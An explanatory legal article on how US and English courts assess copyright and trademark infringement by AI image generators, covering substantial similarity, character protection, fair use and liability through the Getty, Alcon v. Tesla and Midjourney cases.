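# Legal tests for infringement by AI image generators: substantial similarity, trademark dilution and liability for outputs

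## What the law asks about a generated image

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and similar systems were trained on very large collections of existing pictures, many of them under copyright, and they sometimes produce something very close to a photograph, film character or logo that someone else owns. Owners have sued over such pictures in the United States, England, the European Union and China. The courts must decide whether a picture infringes anyone's rights and, if it does, who is liable. Most of the cases are still pending.

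Suppose a person types a short prompt naming a famous film character, and the generator returns a picture of the character in a new scene, with the studio's logo in one corner. The user drew nothing, and nobody at the company picked the image. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney over similar pictures in a federal court in California in June 2025. IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025) describes a 110-page complaint with dozens of prompts and the pictures Midjourney allegedly generated from them. The pictures show Darth Vader, the Minions and Iron Man, among others, and one prompt reads "Princess Elsa singing in front of an ice castle, Frozen animated movie". These are allegations, and the court has not ruled on whether any of the pictures infringes. The logo in the example is based on a separate dispute, in which the photo agency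 Getty Images complained that Stable Diffusion was putting Getty's watermark on generated pictures.

### From noise to picture

*Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the judgment of England's High Court of Justice in Getty's case against the company behind Stable Diffusion, carefully explains how that diffusion model works. During training, the software compresses each picture into a smaller set of numbers and adds a random amount of noise (visual static). A neural network then predicts what the noise was, using the picture's caption. After each batch of pictures, the software adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, to make its next predictions slightly better. Once trained, the network can start from an image of pure static and remove noise in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture that fits the words remains. It does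 not access any training pictures while generating the image.

An image generator's weights mostly hold patterns that many training pictures share, not copies of the pictures themselves. One dataset behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes. Spread over billions of pictures, that file has room for only a byte or two per picture, far too little for even a thumbnail.

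The experts in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to ones it trained on, an ability known as memorisation. They presumed that the main cause is duplication. A picture that appears repeatedly in the training data keeps pushing the weights in the same direction. A famous character may be even easier for a model to learn than any single film still, since posters, stills and fan drawings all show the same face and costume. We can therefore conclude little about any particular output from the fact that the weights are not a collection of stored pictures.

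It matters more to the separate claim that the model is itself an infringing copy, which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected in November 2025. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her conclusion that the model's weights "are not themselves an infringing copy". The next month, Getty obtained permission to appeal on what "infringing copy" means (Tobitt, Press Gazette, 2025).

### What the copyright owner has to prove

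The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, publishes model instructions for judges to give to juries. *17.5 Copyright Infringement* requires the owner to prove ownership of a valid copyright and the copying of original expression from the work. For a generated image, the questions are whether a protected work exists, whether someone copied it, whether the copy took enough of what the law protects, whether the defendant has a defence, and who legally did the copying.

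A well-known film is usually protected by copyright, but the protection doesn't cover everything in it. The U.S. Code's *Title 17* protects pictures and films but not the ideas or concepts in them, whatever form the author has given those ideas. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction* explains this to jurors as the difference between the "what" and the "how". Anyone may draw a young queen who freezes whatever she touches, because that is a "what", while the particular face, hair and gown that a studio's artists gave their queen are a "how". If a user asks for "an ice queen" and gets a woman in a pale dress on a glacier, any resemblance to *Frozen* may come entirely from the shared idea. If the same words produce Elsa, the image also shares the studio's particular design. Many outputs will fall somewhere between these two cases.

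A copyright owner has to show copying, not just resemblance, because two people can make similar pictures independently. The proof can be direct, such as an admission by the defendant, or it can be inferred. A jury may infer copying if the defendant had access to the work and the two works are substantially similar, or if the similarities are striking enough on their own. With an image generator, the obvious place to look for evidence of access is the training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports an order of September 29, 2026, that requires Midjourney to give its opponents complete copies of the image and video datasets behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and behind its video model, including captions. A named person must also declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The owner of Darth Vader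 may hardly need this evidence to show access, but a photographer with a few hundred pictures online probably would.

The copying must also be substantial. A use so slight that an average audience would not recognise its source does not count, so a smudged figure on a poster at the back of a generated street scene might escape where the full-length character in the running example would not. (American courts have a more elaborate test for comparing two works, and it can defeat a claim even when the defendant plainly had the original in mind.)

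"Copying" is itself shorthand. The U.S. Code's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* gives the owner several separate rights, and the running example can touch most of them:

- The right of reproduction covers making a copy, which is what happens when the generator produces a file containing the character.
- The right to prepare derivative works, often called adaptation, covers new works based on the old one. A familiar character in a scene that no film contains is a natural candidate.
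- Distribution means passing copies to the public by sale, rental or lending. A user who sells prints of the picture does this.
- Public display includes showing the picture on a website, and the U.S. Code extends the right to the individual images of a film.

Copyright also includes a right of public performance, which matters more for generated video. Different people may exercise these rights in the same picture. For example, a user who posts the picture displays it, but it is much less clear that the user made it.

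A licence defeats an infringement claim, as does proof of independent creation. Even a proven copy may be lawful under fair use, the defence AI companies rely on most. Courts weigh four factors, which *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Dunning and Bepko, 2026) lists as the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted the defence in suits by book authors against Anthropic and Meta. But both rulings concerned the training of text models, and neither rested on a finding that the models gave users the authors' protected expression. The rulings therefore offer only limited support to a company whose product generates a recognisable Elsa.

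Fair use may also depend on what the user does with the picture. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), the lawyer Randall McCarthy argues that an output may be only a draft that the user will change, and that nobody infringes before the painting is finished. The statute gives some reason to doubt this, because the reproduction right covers making a copy, whatever its maker intends to do with it. The user's plans therefore seem to belong under the fair use defence, where a court could well treat a private joke differently from a line of T-shirts.

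### The logo in the corner

Trademark law has different goals, which the Ninth Circuit's *15.5 Trademark Liability* describes as keeping the public from being misled about where goods and services come from, protecting a business's identity and reputation, and preserving fair competition. A trademark claim doesn't depend on whether the image is creative. A studio's logo in the corner of a generated mountain landscape can raise a claim even if the landscape borrows from no film or photograph. Without the logo, even an exact copy of a frame from the studio's film may not raise one.

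The usual test for trademark infringement is likelihood of confusion, which the Ninth Circuit's *15.6 Infringement* defines as a likelihood that ordinary consumers will be confused about the source, sponsorship, affiliation or approval of the goods. Someone who sees the logo may think that the studio made the picture or licensed the generator. Under the Ninth Circuit's *15.32 Trademark Dilution (15 U.S.C. § 1125(c))*, only famous marks are protected from dilution, which is harm to a mark's distinctiveness or reputation that can occur even if nobody is confused. Both claims require that the defendant used the mark in commerce, which is easier to show for a company selling subscriptions than for a teenager who saves the picture to a phone.

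An image generator can produce a logo that nobody asked for because a network learns fastest from patterns that many training pictures share. Getty puts its watermark, in much the same form, on every picture it shows on its websites, and a mark repeated across so many photographs is about as regular a pattern as the training data will contain.

### Who can be sued

Up to three parties are involved in producing the picture: the developer that trained the model, the provider that offers it to the public, and the user who typed the prompt. Midjourney is both developer and provider. In other cases different companies can hold these roles, and rights owners sometimes sue several companies together. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports a July 2026 suit by a car photography firm against Stability AI, Runway and the art website DeviantArt, which alleges that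 they trained their generators on at least 100,000 of the firm's photographs.

Under American law, a person directly infringes only if they caused the copying, a requirement known as volitional conduct. The Ninth Circuit has asked who was close enough to the copying to count as its most important cause. A defendant meets this test if it exercised control beyond the general running of its site, selected the material, or set the copying in motion, but not if its website merely lets people upload and share files, since the users then do the infringing.

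Image generators fit this scheme badly. The user starts the process with a few words but does none of the drawing. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, Midjourney replied to the studios that its tool builds pictures from scratch at users' request and that it cannot actively police tens of millions of people. The lawyer Robert Rosenberg countered that Midjourney created these pictures, whereas YouTube did not create the videos on its site. Liability may depend heavily on the prompt. A user who types "Elsa" has chosen the character. But if a user types "ice queen" and gets Elsa anyway, the user has chosen very little, and the likeness comes from training data that the developer selected. The case for calling the company the direct infringer then looks considerably stronger.

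If the user is the direct infringer, the company may still face secondary liability, meaning liability for another person's infringement, though the US Supreme Court narrowed this liability in March 2026. According to the lawyer Catherine Keeling, Smith held in the English Getty case that Stability AI, not the person who wrote the prompt, was responsible for the trademarks on its outputs.

### Which country, and how far the case has gone

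Copyright and trademark laws are national, so the same picture can infringe in one country and not in another. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, commits its members to protect one another's authors, but Congress has declared that it operates in the United States only through American law and that nobody can sue under the treaty itself. Getty dropped its English claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Smith wrote that Getty might be able to bring such a claim where the model was trained, but not in England (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

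A ruling's weight also depends on the stage of the case. An American lawsuit opens with a complaint, and the defendant commonly responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. In October 2026, a judge found video makers' claims of harm plausible and let them go ahead with a suit over the training of ByteDance's video generators, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Nobody had yet tested the evidence, and ByteDance may still win. A successful motion does not always end a case either. In August 2026, another judge dismissed a 3D artist's complaint against Meta but allowed the artist to repair it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Such rulings establish, for that court and that complaint, whether a legal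 theory can support a claim at all.

Next the sides exchange evidence. The studios' case against Midjourney had reached this stage in October 2026. PayAuthors reported that Midjourney had also asked the judge to rule for it on one of the secondary liability claims from the written pleadings alone, and that this request was still undecided. After the exchange, either side may seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial where no material fact is in dispute. At this stage the parties need evidence to support their allegations. Meta won summary judgment against a group of book authors partly because they had produced no evidence that its model reproduced their protected expression, as Dunning and Bepko explain. Any remaining claims go to trial, and then perhaps to appeal, unless the parties settle first. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after the judge in its case had sent the claims over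 pirated books to trial, so no jury decided them.

Even a full trial may not settle whether a generated image infringes copyright. Getty's claim that certain outputs of Stable Diffusion infringed its copyrights is the English counterpart of the running example. Stability blocked the prompts that produced those outputs, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on the claim. Getty then dropped the claim shortly before closing arguments, so the High Court of Justice never ruled on it.

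## Alcon v. Tesla: the test of substantial similarity

Tesla unveiled its planned robotaxi, the Cybercab, on October 10, 2024, at a livestreamed event on the Warner Bros. studio lot in Burbank, California. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the future in science fiction films is often dark and dismal. The screen then showed, for about 11 seconds, a man in a long coat from behind, looking out over a ruined city in orange haze. The words "Not This" appeared in the upper left corner. Musk said he loved "Blade Runner" but didn't know whether we want that future.

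Alcon Entertainment, which produced *Blade Runner 2049* (2017), says that earlier that day it had refused Tesla permission to use a still from the film. It says it learned of Tesla's interest only six hours before the event and ruled out any link with the film, partly because it did not want to be associated with Musk. Alcon sued Tesla, Musk and Warner Bros. Discovery. ABC News' *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image* reports Alcon's allegation that Tesla used artificial intelligence to "do it all anyway".

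The parties still dispute how the picture was made. Alcon alleges that someone put the still, or the whole film, into an image generator and asked for a picture of K, the film's hero, surveying the ruins of Las Vegas. Judge George Wu of the US District Court for the Central District of California noted in his first long opinion in the case, *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc., et al* (2025), that Tesla had given Alcon its own explanation and had offered the court an image it said it had licensed to make the slide. Wu declined to consider that image because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss cannot use a defendant's facts to contradict the complaint.

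Alcon sued Tesla and Musk as users of an image generator and has not sued a company for developing or providing one. The defendants allegedly chose the film, gave the generator its instructions and showed the result to the public. Much of the argument is therefore about the two pictures.

### Proving that someone copied

American courts require a copyright owner to prove both "copying" and "unlawful appropriation". Wu took this distinction from *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, the Ninth Circuit's 2020 decision about the opening of "Stairway to Heaven". Copying here means that the maker of the later work actually used the earlier one. Unlawful appropriation means that the maker took enough protected expression to make the works substantially similar.

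Along with access, an inference of copying can rest on "probative similarities", which are similarities that copying would explain better than coincidence. They can include material that copyright does not protect. In *Feist v. Rural* (US Supreme Court, 1991), a telephone company had planted invented entries in its directory, and four of them appeared in a rival's. This was excellent evidence of copying, but the company lost because copyright did not protect its alphabetical listings.

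Without evidence of access, the similarities have to be striking, meaning too close and particular for independent creation to be a realistic explanation. A generated portrait that repeats every fold of the sitter's sleeve from a photograph might qualify, but an image of a man in a coat in front of orange ruins probably would not. Alcon doesn't depend on striking similarity, since it alleges that Tesla already had a high-resolution copy of the still.

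Tesla can try to rebut an inference of copying by proving independent creation. A licensed source image could support this defence, depending on what Tesla did with it. The defence is harder to apply when a user has never seen a work but the generator's developer trained the model on it, because the image may still take its details from the work. Alcon avoids this problem by alleging that Tesla itself had the still.

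Before *Skidmore*, strong proof of access also helped a copyright owner prove unlawful appropriation, because the Ninth Circuit required less similarity when access was greater. The court abandoned this "inverse ratio rule", partly because so many works are now available to everyone online. Tesla's copy of the still may therefore help Alcon prove copying, but it does not reduce the similarity that Alcon must show.

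### Filtering out what nobody owns

Before comparing two works, a court sets aside the parts that copyright does not protect, such as ideas, facts and stock scenes. Stock scenes, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, are elements that almost any treatment of a subject would include. A film about the collapse of civilisation, for example, will have ruined buildings, dust and probably a lone survivor. Copyright does not protect these elements because the first director to use them could then prevent anyone else from making such a film.

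An artist can still own an original selection and arrangement of ordinary elements. The Ninth Circuit gives it broad protection if the idea could be expressed in many ways. If there were only a few, the protection is "thin" and only a virtually identical copy infringes. In *Satava v. Lowry* (2003), a sculptor who encased glass jellyfish in clear glass could not stop a competitor from making similar ones, because much of what the sculptures shared followed from the animal and the medium.

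Photographs often get narrow copyright protection because a camera records things that the photographer did not create. The photographer contributes choices such as angle, lighting, timing and, in a staged picture, pose. The Ninth Circuit found no infringement when Skyy Spirits used new photographs of its blue vodka bottle that resembled an earlier photographer's, because any plain product shot of the bottle would look much the same.

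In *Rentmeester v. Nike* (2018), the Ninth Circuit gave an unusual staged photograph broad protection but still upheld the dismissal of the photographer's suit. Jacobus Rentmeester had photographed Michael Jordan leaping towards a basketball hoop on a grassy hill, in a pose that came from ballet. Nike then made its own photograph of Jordan in a similar leap, against the Chicago skyline. The court accepted that Nike's access to the first photograph and the obvious resemblance raised a presumption of copying. But it concluded that Nike had taken the idea and made its own choices about how to carry it out, because the position of Jordan's limbs, the setting and the composition all differed.

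A prompt to an image generator can describe what a photograph shows without specifying its light or angle. If the generator produces a different light and angle, the user may have copied only the photograph's idea. If it reproduces the photographer's choices, perhaps because the model memorised the picture, a short, general prompt is a poor guide to how much protected expression the output contains.

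### Two comparisons in California, one in New York

The Ninth Circuit compares works twice. Under the extrinsic test, the court filters out unprotected elements and compares the specific, objective ones that remain, and experts can help it do so. For films, courts usually compare plot, themes, dialogue, mood, setting, pace, characters and sequence of events. For pictures, they compare subject, composition, colour and similar features. A judge can end a case at this stage if the protected elements plainly do not match.

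The jury applies the intrinsic test. Mondaq's *Facts Not Feelings* describes it as a subjective comparison, based on whether an ordinary, reasonable audience would find the works substantially similar overall. The traditional phrase, "total concept and feel", comes from a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* reports that the appeals court agreed that most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were not protectable on their own, but found the cards substantially similar when it considered the elements together. A claimant must satisfy both tests, so a judge's finding of objective similarity only gets the case to the jury.

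The Second Circuit, which covers New York, makes one main comparison. In Judge Learned Hand's 1960 version, two works are too similar if an ordinary observer who had not set out to find their differences would tend to overlook them and find the works' aesthetic appeal the same. For works that mix protected and unprotected material, the court uses a "more discerning" observer, who discounts the unprotected material but still considers the whole arrangement. Expert evidence generally helps only to prove that copying took place. Judges can make the comparison themselves, even on a motion to dismiss, if no reasonable jury could find the works similar.

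Both approaches should agree when an output is nearly identical to a photograph. They are more likely to differ when the two images give a similar overall impression but few of the details they share are protected, which describes the Tesla slide fairly well.

### The still against the slide

Alcon registered its copyright in the film, and the still is protected as part of it, so the comparison is uneven: a single slide has no dialogue or pace to compare with the film's. Alcon argued that a film still reminds viewers of the rest of the story and has an "expressive superpower" that ordinary photographs lack. Wu was not persuaded that the Copyright Act treats stills differently, and suggested that Alcon's proposal would be better received in Washington, D.C.

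The descriptions in this table come from Alcon's complaint. The last column applies the general rules to them, because the court has not yet made this comparison.

| Element | Still from the film | Tesla's slide | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | Man with close-cropped hair and a long coat | Much the same, in near silhouette | A man in a coat is an idea; the character K may have separate protection |
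| Vehicle | K's flying car stands beside him | Alcon's description mentions none | A difference in Tesla's favour |
| Place | The ruins of Las Vegas | The abandoned ruins of a city | Mostly a stock scene, unless particular buildings match |
| Light | Orange | Misty orange | Nobody owns the colour, but it counts as part of an arrangement |
| Viewpoint | From behind, as the man surveys the city | Much the same | An old device, which also counts as part of an arrangement |

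Alcon also claimed more abstract elements, including a theme it called "Urgent Human-AI Decision Point" and a mood of anxiety, fear and urgency. These claims are weaker because anyone may make a picture about the dangers of AI, and a viewer seems unlikely to find Alcon's specific theme in an image of a man looking at ruins.

Alcon's best argument is that the slide combines several of the film's choices, when there are countless other ways to show a ruined city: an orange haze, a cropped head, a long coat and a view from behind. Tesla can answer that most of these choices are familiar. Caspar David Friedrich painted a man in a dark coat from behind, gazing over a sea of fog, around 1818. The slide doesn't show the car or any recognisable piece of the film's architecture, so it may share little more than a genre and a colour scheme with the film. Tesla's argument seems somewhat stronger on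 the extrinsic test, but a close match in the placing of the figure and the shapes of the buildings could change that.

Musk's remark about "Blade Runner" may help to prove copying, but Alcon Entertainment (2025) argued in its brief that the remark should also satisfy the extrinsic test under "Estoppel-type Principles", which stop people from denying what they have led others to believe. Wu watched the presentation and found that Musk had referred to "Blade Runner", or at most suggested that the slide depicted it, without clearly identifying the slide as a scene from the film. Even a clear statement would be odd proof of substantial similarity. A painter who says that a plain orange square represents *Blade Runner 2049* has revealed the source of the idea without taking the film's expression.

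### The tattoo of Miles Davis

A dispute unrelated to AI may soon change the intrinsic test. Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis in 1989 with a finger to his lips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed note that Sedlik directed the pose, lighting, hair, clothing and Davis's expression, which are the kinds of choices that copyright protects in a portrait. Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, later used the photograph for a realistic tattoo on a friend's arm. She traced it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026).

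A jury nevertheless decided that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. Naraghi's *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective* explains that the jury did find pictures of the tattooing process substantially similar, because they contained a reproduction of the photograph itself. Von Drachenberg was not liable for her posts of the process because they were fair use.

Three judges of the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict on January 2, 2026, but two of them, Kim Wardlaw and Anthony Johnstone, wrote separately to criticise the intrinsic test. Haug Partners' *Intrinsic Test Called into Question as Ninth Circuit Affirms Jury Verdict* describes them as openly questioning whether the test should remain decisive. A jury's reaction to the "feel" of two pictures gives an appeals court very little to check, even when one artist traced the other's work. The test's use of the word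 "concept" is also hard to reconcile with a statute that does not protect concepts.

A three-judge panel must follow the circuit's earlier decisions, so replacing the test requires a larger group of judges, sitting "en banc". On June 9, 2026, Chief Judge Murguia ordered an en banc rehearing of *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* after a majority of the eligible judges voted for it, and vacated the panel's opinion. Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case* reports that Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges at the argument to stop using the intrinsic test. The Ninth Circuit's *Status of Pending En Banc Cases* lists the case as argued on September 29, 2026, and awaiting a decision.

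Removing the intrinsic test without replacing it would help copyright owners, who currently have to pass both tests. A photographer whose lighting and composition reappear in a generated portrait would no longer lose because jurors felt that the two pictures had different moods. Alcon would gain less, since its main difficulty is probably the objective comparison. The judges could also replace the test with another, and nobody can yet say whom that would favour.

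### A copy made along the way

In his tentative ruling of February 3 on Alcon's third amended complaint, Wu did not compare the still with the slide (US District Court for the Central District of California, *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc., et al*, 2026). He reasoned that Alcon also had a plausible theory of "literal copying", which did not seem to require a finding of substantial similarity. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* confirms that the court denied the motion to dismiss.

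Under this theory, the infringement happened when someone uploaded the still to the generator. That copy would have been complete and exact before the generator produced anything. Even if the finished picture had looked nothing like the still, Alcon could claim that the upload infringed its copyright, because the right of reproduction covers the copy that Tesla allegedly made.

Tesla replied that only the finished picture mattered. It quoted *DuMond v. Reilly*, a 2021 decision about novels in which Wu himself had written that the method of copying "matters not at all". Wu answered that the author in that case had complained only about the finished book, whereas Alcon complained about both the slide and the copying that allegedly led to it. He pointed to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors' suit that led to the $1.5 billion settlement, as a sign that courts now allow claims over such "intermediate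 copying" to proceed. He added that older cases might be of limited use in the age of AI.

The principle predates generative AI. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that copying a game maker's code to study it could infringe even if the resulting product did not, though it found that the copying in that case was fair use. Wu therefore did not need to make much new law to let Alcon's theory go forward.

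Wu also had reasons to think the alleged upload plausible. Tesla allegedly already had the still and had only about five hours to change its plans after the refusal. Musk owns or controls xAI, whose Grok system can generate images, and the slide broadly resembles the still. Tesla objected that common generators do not accept video, which would make an upload of the whole film unlikely. Wu could not consider this objection because it relied on facts outside the complaint, and it would not rule out an upload of the still anyway.

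Alcon will need evidence for this theory. If Tesla can show from its records that it started from the licensed image and never uploaded anything of Alcon's, the claim of literal copying may well fail. Alcon would then have to rely on comparing the still with the slide, which is a harder case to make. The theory is also little use against someone who only types a prompt, because that person gives the generator only words, and any earlier copying of the film took place when the developer trained the model.

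Wu postponed the question of fair use because it depended on untested facts. The event promoted Tesla's products, and Alcon alleged that carmakers regularly pay for associations with films. Alcon also said it had been discussing an exclusive partnership with a car brand for a *Blade Runner* television series, which an unlicensed association with Tesla might spoil. The parties also disputed the extent of the copying. Wu thought fair use probably could not be properly assessed before summary judgment, and noted that Tesla and Musk would have to prove the defence.

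### Did Alcon seem to endorse the cars?

Alcon also sued for false association under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, arguing that the slide and Musk's remark suggested that the studio had approved of Tesla. It claimed rights in the name "Blade Runner 2049", in recognisable stills and in the character K. In his 2025 opinion, Wu found several problems with this claim. Musk had said only "Blade Runner", while Alcon had claimed rights in the sequel's longer title. That difference alone might not have defeated the claim, because a similar name can infringe. But Alcon makes films and Tesla sells cars, and the Ninth Circuit decisions Alcon cited all involved competitors.

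Wu also applied the *Rogers* test, which protects the use of a name in an expressive work unless the name has no artistic relevance or explicitly misleads people about the source or content. The test does not apply if the defendant uses the name as its own trademark. Musk mentioned "Blade Runner" to contrast the film's bleak future with the one Tesla was promising, and Wu considered this use artistically relevant and not explicitly misleading. The judge was also wary of creating what an earlier decision had called a "species of mutant copyright law", because Alcon's real complaint was that Tesla had used the content of its film, which copyright already covers.

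Gizmodo's *Blade Runner 2049 AI Lawsuit* reports that the trademark claim was dismissed while the copyright claim survived. The trademark claim did not involve dilution, and the slide contained no studio logo, so Judge Wu's reasoning may not apply to a generator that puts someone else's mark on its images.

### Who is still in the case

Alcon's direct infringement claim against Warner was much weaker than its case against Tesla. Warner had provided the venue and tried to obtain permission for the still. Wu concluded that this was not volitional conduct, since Alcon had offered no facts showing that Warner selected the slide or controlled its use. By October 2025, Alcon was claiming direct infringement against Tesla and Musk, but only contributory infringement against Warner. Zazoom's *Blade Runner 2049* (2026) reports that Alcon and Warner settled in November on undisclosed terms, while the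 case against Tesla and Musk continues. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Tesla and Musk have also raised a free-speech defence under the First Amendment.

Arguing that the image generator made the picture would probably not help Tesla and Musk much. Alcon accuses them of displaying the picture publicly as well as making it, and public display is a separate exclusive right. If the slide took enough protected expression from the film, a user who chose to show it to a worldwide audience could be liable for displaying it, even if a court decided that the software or the company behind it had made the picture.

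## Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. v. Midjourney: protected characters

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which builds an image generator and sells access to it, whereas Alcon sued the people who allegedly used one. When Disney and Universal filed in June 2025, most of the 41 copyright suits against AI companies did not concern outputs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Did Midjourney just awaken the sleeping giant?* (2025). Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September over Superman, Bugs Bunny and other characters. Judge John Kronstadt of the federal court in Los Angeles consolidated the two cases for all purposes, including trial, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt consolidates Disney and Warner Brothers' suit v. Midjourney* (2025) reports.

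No judge has decided whether any of Midjourney's pictures infringe. Most public information about the pictures comes from the studios, though Midjourney has admitted some of the surrounding facts. Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls the service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. Midjourney's answer, filed in August 2025, calls it "an instrument for user expression". Midjourney charges between $10 and $120 a month, and the cheapest plan covers about 200 images. It admits that it had nearly 21 million subscribers in September 2024 and took in more than $200 million in 2023.

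### When copyright protects a character

A user who asks for Yoda in a supermarket gets a scene that no film contains, so there is no single frame to compare with the picture. The studios registered copyrights in films and television episodes, and argue that these also cover the characters.

The Ninth Circuit set out its current test for characters in *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015). Mark Towle built and sold replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car, and the court held that the car was itself a protected character. A character qualifies if it meets three conditions:

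1. It has physical as well as conceptual qualities. A figure on a screen normally has both.
2. Its creator has drawn it clearly enough that people recognise it as the same character wherever it appears. Its traits must stay consistent, though its appearance may change somewhat.
3. It is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression. A magician in ordinary magician's clothes would fail.

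The test excludes some characters. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Disney against the creator of the Moodsters, colour-coded characters who each stood for an emotion, who claimed that Disney had copied them in *Inside Out*. The court ruled this way partly because the Moodsters' looks and names had changed from one version to the next. In 2025 it refused to protect "Eleanor", a series of Ford Mustangs in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films, because the cars had no consistent look or personality.

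Princess Elsa should pass the test fairly easily. Disney and Universal describe her as a princess who controls ice and snow, with a glittering blue dress and flowing, light blond hair. This description includes both physical and conceptual qualities. She appears in *Frozen*, its sequel and two shorter films on the studios' list of works, and audiences recognise her in all of them even when she changes clothes.

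The third condition needs more thought because ice queens are an old idea. Hans Christian Andersen's "The Snow Queen", published in 1844, inspired *Frozen*. Disney's claim therefore has to rest on the particular combination its artists created, including the face, the braid, the gown and a power that frightens the woman who has it. That combination seems distinctive enough to meet the condition.

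Several other characters in the complaint also have older sources. Snow White, Aladdin and the Little Mermaid come from old stories that anyone may retell, so a generated picture infringes only if it copies something Disney added. Stormtroopers raise a different difficulty because they are anonymous soldiers in identical armour, and Midjourney's lawyers call them "characters or character-types". But the Batmobile was protected as a character without having a personality, and stormtrooper armour is about as recognisable as any costume in film.

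Midjourney does not seem to be preparing to contest strongly whether the characters qualify for protection. In its answer, it admits that Elsa, Darth Vader, Shrek and others are characters in the films and have at least some of the traits that the studios list, but says it lacks the information to admit that the studios own the copyrights. If the characters qualify, comparing the two works should be simpler than for the Tesla slide, because Midjourney's pictures allegedly show the characters themselves, including their costumes.

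### The prompts

The complaint shows Midjourney's images next to official images of the characters. The prompts vary a good deal in how much they ask for, and the table gives examples from across the range.

| What the prompt contains | Prompt | Character that allegedly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| A character's name | "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda |
| A character's name | "Homer Simpson, animated" | Homer Simpson |
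| The name of a film or studio | "How to Train Your Dragon" | Hiccup and Toothless |
| The name of a film or studio | "Pixar" | Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* |
| A close description | "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | The Minions |
| A request for a film frame | "popular movie screencap" | Iron Man |
| A general subject | "animated toys" | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| A general subject | "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man |

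Most of the prompts that don't name a character come from tests that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen published in January 2024. The studios supplied "Superhero fight scene" themselves. Warner's complaint similarly alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman and Batman.

Some of these examples are better evidence than others that Midjourney produces characters unasked. Anyone who types "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" has described a Minion and probably wants one. A request for a "popular movie screencap" is a request for a frame from an existing film. "Animated toys" and "Superhero fight scene" are much better evidence. There are countless ways to draw a superhero, and a person who commissioned the scene from an illustrator would normally expect new superheroes.

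Whether a user asked for a character affects who caused the copying, as with the "ice queen" prompt that returns Elsa. It also affects fair use, because a user can hardly have meant to parody a character they didn't ask for. Even careful users can be liable, because American copyright law does not require intent. Someone who publishes a generated picture can infringe without knowing that the character belongs to anyone, which is more likely with a minor character from an old cartoon than with Spider-Man.

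A guardrail is a measure that blocks prompts or outputs likely to infringe. One that works from a list of forbidden names would block the prompt "Yoda" but not "Superhero fight scene", which can produce an image of Spider-Man. To block that image, Midjourney would have to check it before showing it to the user. Disney and Universal say that other AI services already use both methods, and they point out that Midjourney blocks nudity and some violence. Midjourney admits that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works, but denies that it has to.

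The studios also rely on Midjourney's "Explore" page, a public gallery of pictures made for subscribers. Searches there for "Iron Man", "Shrek" and about thirty other terms allegedly returned pictures of the characters, often with the prompts that produced them. The studios or their allies wrote the prompts for the other examples, but ordinary subscribers apparently requested these pictures, which makes this evidence stronger in one respect. The gallery also supports a separate claim for public display.

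Midjourney answers that the studios should have reported individual pictures under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that protects some online services if they remove infringing material after a proper notice. That procedure could remove a picture of Shrek from the gallery, but it would not stop the generator from making another one.

### Fair use of a finished picture

Midjourney has raised fair use against all of the studios' claims, including those about outputs, but the two 2025 rulings it cites concern training text models. The four fair use factors look considerably less favourable to Midjourney for a picture of Homer Simpson than for training a model.

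The first fair use factor is the purpose of the use. Midjourney argues that people make pictures of popular characters for many legitimate reasons, including non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, and social criticism. It adds that it cannot know whether a picture infringes without a notice from the owner and information about how someone is using it. The studios reply that Midjourney is a business selling pictures of their characters, much like the publisher of a licensed colouring book. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court compared the purpose of the specific use with the purpose of the original. It found that licensing a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from.

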